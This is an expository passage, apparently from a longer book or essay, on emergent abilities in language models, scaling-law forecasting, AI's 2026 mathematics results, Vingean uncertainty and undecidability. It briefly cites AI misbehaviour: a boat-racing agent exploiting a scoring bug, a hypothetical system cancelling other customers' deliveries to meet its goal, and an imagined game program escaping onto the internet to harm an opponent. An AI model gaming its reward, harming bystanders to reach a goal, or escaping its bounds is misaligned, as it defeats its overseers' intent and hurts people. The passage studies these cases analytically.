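Language models let researchers look for thresholds directly, because developers train similar networks at many sizes. They measure size by the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) or by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They measure prediction error by the loss. If a model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is 1 bit. At 1/8 it is 3 bits. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is

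L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Developers fit the other constants to small models and use them to forecast a large model's loss.

The loss is a poor predictor of whether a model can do a particular task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), called attention to this odd combination of predictable average loss and unpredictable abilities. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher scored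 under 30 per cent at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 per cent at 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose one in a million tokens in the text is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 bits to zero, it has learned to add three-digit numbers, but its average loss across the text has fallen by only three millionths of a bit.

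Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

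However, Wei and colleagues' own examples count against a common critical size. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ training operations, while step-by-step reasoning in several languages began to help at 2.9 × 10²³, more than 3,000 times as many. They also warned that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. So if language models have thresholds, the thresholds differ by task and change with the training.

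### The scoring objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p²⁰:

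| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When a good model gets a little better, its score rises slightly if correct steps are counted, but if only perfect answers count, an ability seems to appear from almost nothing. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a success rate of about 1 per cent will more often than not score zero on 50 questions.

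Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect match, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Many of the claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of those claims relied on one of two scores, both of which give either full marks or none. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

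The objection takes much of the drama out of GPT-3's additions. If we treat each sum as four separate digits, success rates of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to accuracies per digit of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent. The last two models also differ in size by a factor of 13, with nothing between them, so nobody could have seen a gradual rise there. (Mistakes in different digits are not really independent, so the figures are rough.)

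Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it does not show why the quality of intermediate steps should suddenly rise.

The jump is also real in one sense, whatever explains it. A program that crashes or a proof with a hole in it may be useless, so the difference between 1 and 82 per cent is what matters to someone who needs a complete answer. But that person could have predicted the jump by measuring the accuracy per step. The scoring objection is therefore a stronger argument against the claim that jumps are unforeseeable than against the claim that they happen.

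### Forecasting scores

Choosing a gentler score has let researchers forecast some abilities from small models but not others, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. A 2024 paper still had the title *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear pattern.

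Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. On a test of common sense, one group found that performance rose and fell, while another group, which used a different number of answer choices, found a smooth curve. A reading test seemed to show no trend in one study because the models were too similar, but a trend appeared when a wider range of models was tested.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success. Working at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that a short formula described the scores on twelve popular benchmarks:

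−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and C is the amount of computation used in training. With α = 0.2, for illustration, a model that scores 5 per cent would go to 15, 30, 47, 62 and 74 per cent with successive tenfold increases in computation. The curve is smooth and S-shaped, but anyone who tested only the first and fourth models would see a jump from 5 to 47 per cent. When the team fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the computation, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

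That is good forecasting, but it leaves out the part of the curve where a threshold would be. The team fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when an ability that no existing model shows will first appear.

Careless training adds to the noise. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each update, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of settings for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not see the smooth law for the loss with 4 settings per size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Even then, small errors in a fitted law compound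 when researchers extend it to much larger models.

### The same training with different results

Developers usually train one model at each size. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

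Random variation between training runs can make gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the chance that a run learns the ability is 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent at four successive sizes. The typical run fails at the second size and succeeds at the third, although the chance of success rose only from 40 to 60 per cent. A laboratory that trains one model per size will see a jump at the size where its run first succeeds, and another laboratory may see it at a different size. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that results jumped with size for one random seed and rose in almost a straight line for another.

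The two groups remained when the team scored answers with a continuous measure based on the loss, so they were not an artifact of right-or-wrong scoring. The team found the same split in a larger language model, with 500 million parameters, after resetting part of it with 80 different seeds and training each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. Only some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, yet the overall training losses of all the runs formed a single smooth cluster. This is evidence against a common assumption in forecasting, that models with the same loss and training data have the same abilities.

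The addition experiment also had a real threshold. No single-layer network learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one model per size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and studied models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. Some of the small models never learned it. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it abruptly, but at different points in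 training.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a network uses when it predicts the next one. The researchers took only a few attention patterns from the first saved copy of the network that could do the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of the task, so it already had nearly everything else it needed. In a simpler artificial task, building in the right pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. So these jumps are real events inside a network, and they happen when it learns which tokens to attend to.

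Researchers can forecast some abrupt changes in language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form, based on how much text the model processes at once. Induction heads are attention patterns that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They form abruptly, but the formula predicted when, and it held for three different seeds. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear in each separate run of small models by watching for an internal change that comes before it.

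Howe also tested the warning sign on runs in which he had made the ability impossible to learn. In an artificial language where the early change was useful on its own, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten such runs. A stricter rule that also looked for the rest of the mechanism gave none. This is encouraging, but using the rule requires knowing which ability to expect and roughly how a network would implement it. Nobody knows this for most of the surprising abilities people hoped for or feared.

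### Mathematics in 2026

By August 2026 many mathematicians were speaking of a phase transition in what AI could do, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In December 2025 two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had started giving batches of Erdős's open problems to GPT-5.2. Their first apparent success, on Christmas morning, was on a problem that Erdős himself had solved in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had a solution to another problem, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

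The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that people and AI, separately or together, solved about 50 Erdős problems in the first months of the year. Several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, which applied tools from number theory to geometry, was much harder. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results by an unreleased model called Astra, and in September it solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

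On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. The model solved or advanced 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it had tried about 4,000 and failed on the vast majority. The September result had taken 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, while an average result in October took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

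Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

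At the start of December 2025, nobody could point to an Erdős problem that AI had been the first to solve on its own. A year later, AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. People understandably call this a phase transition, but steady growth in ability would also have produced a sudden rise in the number of open problems solved. A problem stays open because the people who tried it failed, so the list of open problems begins roughly where human ability ends. A system that improved steadily from school algebra to university exams to competition problems would solve none of them for years, and then a great many within months. The number of open problems solved is another all-or-nothing score, and its threshold is the difficulty at which people fail.

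The rise is steeper for proofs because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. By the same arithmetic, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing an argument of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing one of about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the system complete arguments about ten times as long with the same reliability, which may be enough to go from an exercise to a research paper.

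The few success rates on record look more like fast growth than a sudden jump. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open and solved four, or 0.6 per cent. The team also found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, or 2.5 per cent. OpenAI's October figure comes to about 9 per cent. Each rate is roughly four times the one from four or five months earlier. This is weak evidence, since the companies used different models and different problems, and the October figure includes partial progress.

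Progress on open mathematical problems does not fit a single rising level of ability. If machines found problems hard in the same order as people do, they should have solved nearly everything easier than the Riemann hypothesis before proving it. But in August, 652 of the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website were still open, and only weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried. Very few of those problems can be harder than the Riemann hypothesis by human standards. Bloom describes the frontier of knowledge as "very spiky". A system may be well above human ability in one area and still below it in another, in which case no single moment counts as crossing the threshold.

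The famous results also can't be placed on one curve, because people and computing power contributed different amounts to each. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof. He began with a simpler setting, moved to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A model working alone on a list of problems has no such guidance. The fall in cost between September and October is not clear evidence of a break either, because the problems were different, and two of the most ambitious October results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, were the exceptions that needed more than a nominal amount of computing. A fair test would give successive models the same problems, graded for difficulty beforehand, with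 the same budget and no human help.

So the record supports rapid growth, which took AI past a human-set bar at different times in different areas, better than it supports a general change in kind. Forecasters foresaw the direction. After the May result, Timothy Gowers predicted that AI would soon solve problems whose difficulty nobody could easily play down afterwards. Experts' mistakes were mostly about timing, as Bloom's was with the unit distance problem.

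AlphaGo produced an intelligent surprise in 2016, even though it could only play Go, because it was better at Go than the people watching. If there is a threshold for this kind of surprise, it depends on the observers as much as on the machine.

Turing's question about supercritical machines was whether one idea leads to more. The unit distance disproof did well by that standard. Within days mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems, and four of these mathematicians, including Bloom, later disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. But people did this later work, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that publishing proofs in bulk cuts short this kind of follow-up. It is too early to know what the Riemann proof will lead to, which Alpöge released as code without a conventional paper to explain it.

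## Predicting the result without predicting the action

Most people who watched AlphaGo could not have predicted its next move, but many could have made a sensible bet on who would win. Several arguments about how well people could predict a smarter machine's behaviour are based on this difference.

### The Deep Blue argument

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Early in his career he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In a 1993 essay, which Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with minds greater than their own.

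Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since around 2000, developed this into an argument about chess. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, applies it to Deep Blue. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make that move yourself and play at least as well. So people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot foresee its moves without a machine's help. Predicting the program's moves exactly is even harder than playing as well as it does, because the predictor also has to reproduce its mistakes.

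Even so, the programmers could be almost certain that Deep Blue would beat most opponents. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't guess whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that it will end up at the airport.

Vingean uncertainty is being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but confident of the result. Yudkowsky called it "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

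### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a forecast in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and the general formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Suppose you think Deep Blue will choose among four moves, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Your uncertainty is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. With no idea which of the four was likeliest, you would have 2 bits, so your knowledge of chess has helped very little. If you also give Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of winning, your uncertainty about whether it will win is only about 0.08 bits.

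The 99 per cent is reasonable if Deep Blue is playing an amateur. In the 1997 match against Kasparov, it won two games, lost one and drew three. Even a forecaster who knew those frequencies in advance would have had 1.46 bits of uncertainty about the result of each game, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three possible results. So the confidence in Vingean uncertainty depends on the agent being much more skilled than whatever it is up against, not just smarter than the observer.

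The contrast between 1.85 and 0.08 bits is also less remarkable than it looks, because coin tosses show a similar contrast without any intelligence. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's essays, objected that we can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads, even though we can't predict any single toss. A series of 1,000 tosses has 1,000 bits of uncertainty, yet the number of heads will be between 450 and 550 about 99.9 per cent of the time.

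Yudkowsky answered this with another thought experiment, in which a second computer opponent picks its moves at random according to your own probabilities for Deep Blue's move. Your forecast for its next move is the same as for Deep Blue's, but you should expect to beat it. If your probabilities are accurate, it will choose the same move as Deep Blue only 30 per cent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). You would match Deep Blue 40 per cent of the time by always playing the move you thought most likely.

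A surprising move should also make you more worried if Deep Blue plays it, but encourage you if the random player does. Assume that Deep Blue always plays the best move. In positions like this one, the move to which you gave a probability of 0.1 is then the best move one time in ten. If Deep Blue plays it, this must be one of those times. The random player picks it whether or not it is good, so nine times out of ten it is a mistake.

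You can work out the total of the coin tosses from the probabilities of the separate tosses, but your probabilities for Deep Blue's separate moves aren't enough to predict the result of the game unless you also know that it is choosing moves in order to win.

This is possible because, as Turing observed, nobody sees everything that follows from what they know. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that standard probability theory cannot represent this ignorance because it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from their beliefs. An observer with unlimited time to calculate could work out Deep Blue's moves and would have no Vingean uncertainty about them.

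Systems much simpler than chess programs can also produce predictable results by unpredictable steps. Someone who doesn't know the weather can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees, but not when it will switch on the heating. This observer lacks information about the weather, whereas an observer of Deep Blue lacks the ability to work out the move.

### Approving a successor

Vinge's principle matters most to someone deciding whether to switch on a system smarter than themselves. It implies that a designer, whether a person or a program that rewrites its own code, must approve such a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

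Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes how Deep Blue's programmers did this. They did not know in advance what moves it or Kasparov would make, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations, and concluded that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so. They knew that whatever move it played, it would have found no move with a higher score.

Predicting the result is harder for systems with more freedom. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an AI general. Engineers might verify with existing methods that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and can devise strategies they never considered. Designers can still test a successor in sample situations. The principle only rules out checking every situation in advance, because if they could do that, the successor would not be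 smarter than they are.

The usual mathematical model of rational choice says that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. To evaluate building a successor by following the consequences forward, the agent would have to work out what the successor would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who argue that the model therefore fails to reflect the principle that a result can be predicted without predicting the action. They turned to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, although they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

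*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no wish to modify its later self. The first theorem covers an agent that chooses a complete policy, a table of what to do in every situation, in a single calculation. If only behaviour affects success, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. But the theorem avoids the hard part of the problem, where the later self still has decisions to make.

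Their second theorem is more realistic because it lets the agent decide each situation separately, but the proof assumes that these choices fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to look for more specific assumptions. So the theory does not yet give a designer much practical help in deciding whether to trust a smarter successor.

### Yampolskiy's proof

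In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a proof of his claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
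4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Whether this argument works depends on how many decisions line 1 covers. If it covers every decision in every possible situation, line 3 is hard to reject, because a person who could predict them all could match the superintelligence at anything by following their own forecasts, however they arrived at them. But the conclusion is then very weak, because it means only that the person will fail to predict at least one decision. That is true even of someone who predicts 999,999 out of a million correctly.

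Yampolskiy seems to have accepted this reading. The 2020 journal version of his paper is subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. His survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), marks the proof as not rigorous because the proof never defines "superhuman". The survey adds that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and raises the question of how much predictability would be sufficient.

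If line 1 covers only some of the superintelligence's decisions, line 3 fails. For example, a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. If the child threatens to complete a row and the superintelligence has no winning move, the child can predict that it will block. This does not make the child as smart as the superintelligence, because extra intelligence can't improve on perfect play. Perfect play can be predictable in general, but not always down to the exact move, since several moves may be equally good. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy himself treats a fixed program for this game as fully controllable and explainable.

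Even in complicated domains, many decisions are obvious. A superintelligent driver will brake when a child runs into the road. Someone can predict thousands of such decisions and still miss the few that need superior intelligence.

A person can also predict decisions far beyond their own ability by running a copy of the program, as with Samuel's checkers player. A reader's comment on Arbital's page adds that anyone could in principle run Deep Blue by hand on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person examining one per second would need more than six years to do one second of its work. Arbital's version of the principle still holds because it excludes machine aid, but Yampolskiy does not mention machines or time limits in his proof.

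Predicting a program by running a copy of it has practical drawbacks. To foresee a whole game against Kasparov, the programmers would have needed Kasparov's replies too. If programmers are worried that a system is dangerous, running a copy may be dangerous as well. Whether there is always a quicker way than running the program is a question for the theory of computation.

Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can still beat guessing, and this is true even for a poor chess player predicting a master's move. If the master has 37 legal moves and the player has no idea which is most likely, the player has 5.2 bits of uncertainty. Ruling out 17 obviously bad moves reduces this to 4.3 bits, though the player still can't tell which move the master will make.

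Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't establish this stronger claim, because a system's actions might be unpredictable and still all lead to acceptable results. In the same paper, he quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who suggest that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. No complicated technology is perfectly safe, including bridges, for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

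### Unpredictable without being smarter

People may also fail to predict an agent that is less intelligent than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee its strategies, whether or not it is smarter than they are. In a rich domain, one with a huge variety of possible strategies, a program may search a part that people have trouble exploring, and its strategies can then surprise them even if it is less competent overall.

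*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a good example in a footnote. A program trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a bug that let it collect points by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Any child would have understood racing better, but would probably have tried to reach the finishing line.

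As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy's 2019 paper estimates surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. The boat doesn't fit this rule, because the person was more intelligent and was still surprised. In noughts and crosses, even an enormous difference can produce no surprise. The kind of task and the way the agent searches matter at least as much as the difference in intelligence.

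Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know to win with strategies they would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. Move 37 was a milder case, because the professionals it surprised knew the rules and could study its merits afterwards.

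How uncontainable an agent can be depends on how well people already understand the domain. In the arguments Yampolskiy collects, human psychology is a likely source of surprises because it is complicated and people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence one another. Chemistry leaves less room for surprise, and even a very intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. A small domain doesn't guarantee safety, because even a simple game runs on a computer in the real world. A hypothetical example on Arbital is a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

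### What outcome prediction requires

You have to know that your friend wants to take you to the airport and can find the way to predict that he will get you there. Deep Blue's success was unusually easy to predict because its programmers had written its goal into the code and it had a record of games against strong players. People may not know another AI system's goal or how capable it is.

The boat shows that an observer who is wrong about a program's goal can be surprised by both its actions and its result. Anyone who thought the program was trying to win the race would have predicted, with some confidence, that it would reach the finish. An observer who knew that it was trying to maximise points could at least have predicted a high score.

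Watching an agent for longer may not reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which specifies the agent's goal, and a planner p, which turns that goal into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any R, some p produces exactly that behaviour from R. Suppose a chess program loses almost every game. It might be trying to win but planning badly, trying to lose and planning well, or following a fixed list of moves with no goal.

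Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help identify someone's goals. For any planner p and reward R, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R), so the reversed planner with the reversed reward behaves exactly like the original pair. The two minus signs barely lengthen the description. The fixed list of moves is simpler than a realistic account of someone's goals and biases.

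This matters as soon as the agent's abilities change. If the losing chess program gets a better planner, it will start to win if its goal was to win, or lose more skilfully if its goal was to lose, so the same record supports opposite forecasts. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about how machines could infer human preferences, point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. For example, people assume that a struggling beginner is trying to win, not losing on purpose. It is less clear that the same assumptions hold for machines.

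Looking inside the system can supply the missing evidence, as it did for Deep Blue, but a neural network's weights contain no explicit statement of its goal. Its developers know what they rewarded during training. That knowledge is useful, but the boat's designers had it too and still did not predict the result.

Even when an agent's goal is clear, you can use it to predict the result only if you also know that the agent usually succeeds at tasks of that kind. The OpenAI model behind the October 2026 results was plainly trying to solve the mathematical problems it was given, but someone who knew only its success rate of about 9 per cent should have predicted failure on any particular problem.

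Someone can correctly predict that an agent will achieve its goal and still miss most of what people care about. In chess, only the result matters. In other settings, as Yampolskiy points out, there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them have harmful side effects. Suppose a company tells an AI system to deliver a large order by Friday. The manager may correctly predict that the order will arrive on time but not foresee that the system will cancel every other customer's delivery to free the lorries.

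The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more optimistic about predicting a world with superintelligent machines. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that advanced technology would let such machines shape the world to fit their values, so one could predict a good deal by working out what values their creators will have. Like the airport example, but on a much larger scale, this assumes that the machines are competent and that their creators succeed in giving them the intended values.

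Other predictions need less knowledge of the goal. Arbital's contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. Its hard metal pipes and superconducting cables would still make sense, because strength and efficient power are useful for many purposes. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. This requires no knowledge of an agent's goals, but we learn only what the agent will not do.

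## What an outside observer cannot compute in advance

An observer with a program's complete code and input can try to predict what the program will do by running a copy. But the copy may never finish, so the observer never gets an answer, or it may take as long as the original, so the prediction comes too late to be useful. A short proof shows that no method avoids both problems for every program.

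### The halting theorem

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one that isn't. The code is only a few lines long, but predicting whether it will ever stop means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because however many numbers it has checked, a later one could still be the exception.

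The halting theorem says that no program can examine the code of every other program and always report correctly whether it will stop. Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, wrote in a letter to *The Computer Journal* that Turing had explained the proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953 and that he had promptly forgotten it. He had worried that the proof must be long, but his own version takes only a few lines:

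1. Suppose that someone has written a program T that always reports correctly whether a program will stop.
2. Use T to write another program, P, which applies T to P's own code. If T reports that P will stop, P goes into an endless loop. If T reports that P will run forever, P stops at once.
3. If T reports that P will stop, P runs forever, so T is wrong.
4. If T reports that P will run forever, P stops, so T is wrong again.
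5. T therefore gives a wrong answer about P in either case, which contradicts line 1.

Line 2 requires a program that can obtain a copy of its own code, which programmers know how to write. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes a proof of the theorem that was checked by a computer, after Boyer and Moore supplied some definitions and intermediate steps.

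P contains no randomness and isn't hard to predict, since anyone with a copy of T can run it on P, read the answer and forecast the opposite. P defeats only T, and defeating a different predictor would take a different program. The theorem shows that no single method can predict every program, but it doesn't identify any program that nobody can predict.

Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. An observer could in principle wait to see which happens, but the Manchester machine had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

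The same argument works with a deadline. Imagine a predictor that always reports within half a minute whether a program will stop within a minute on the same kind of computer. A program could run this predictor on its own code and do the opposite. If the prediction is that the program will stop in time, the program waits until the minute is over. Otherwise it stops immediately, with almost half a minute to spare. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no method can forecast every program in half the time the program would take. But this argument assumes that the program can run the predictor in time. If the observer's computer is a thousand times faster, the program can't finish running the predictor before the deadline, and the observer can run the program to see what it does.

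Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes a version for physics by the computer scientist David Wolpert. In the early 1800s Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knew the position and velocity of every particle and could calculate the whole future. Suppose the demon is itself part of the universe, and someone asks it whether the universe will be one in which its answer to this question is not yes. Either answer makes itself false. Scott Aaronson commented that this kind of limit had "always seemed pretty obvious to me". (Seth Lloyd's theorem about deciders applies similar reasoning to agents that try to foresee their own decisions.)

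### Rice's theorem

No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that the same is true of any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

For example, a company might want a checker that always reports correctly whether a payroll program could ever produce a negative wage. With such a checker, the company could find out whether any other program, A, will stop. It would write a payroll program that first runs A, ignoring its output, and then sets every wage to minus one pound. This program produces a negative wage only if A stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

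Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines. It also does not rule out checking a particular payroll program, which may be easy. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Computational irreducibility

Both proofs use programs that someone has built to cause trouble. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, thinks that programs nobody designed to be awkward are often hard to predict too. His favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. It starts with a row containing one black cell, and each row determines the next. If the cell above and to the left is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. If the cell above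 and to the left is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. The first five rows, with # for black, are:

```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

The centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, and continues with no obvious pattern. The direct way to find the centre cell after n steps is to compute the rows in between, which takes on the order of n² cell updates.

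Rule 90 is similar, but a new cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, it produces nested triangles, and any cell's colour can be calculated without running the earlier steps. After n steps, the cell 2k − n places to the right of the centre is black exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where k has one. After a million steps, this takes about twenty comparisons instead of roughly a trillion updates.

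In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes. An observer may know the rule and the starting state exactly and still have no faster way to find the outcome than to run the system. This differs from chaos, where forecasts fail because the observer's measurements contain small errors.

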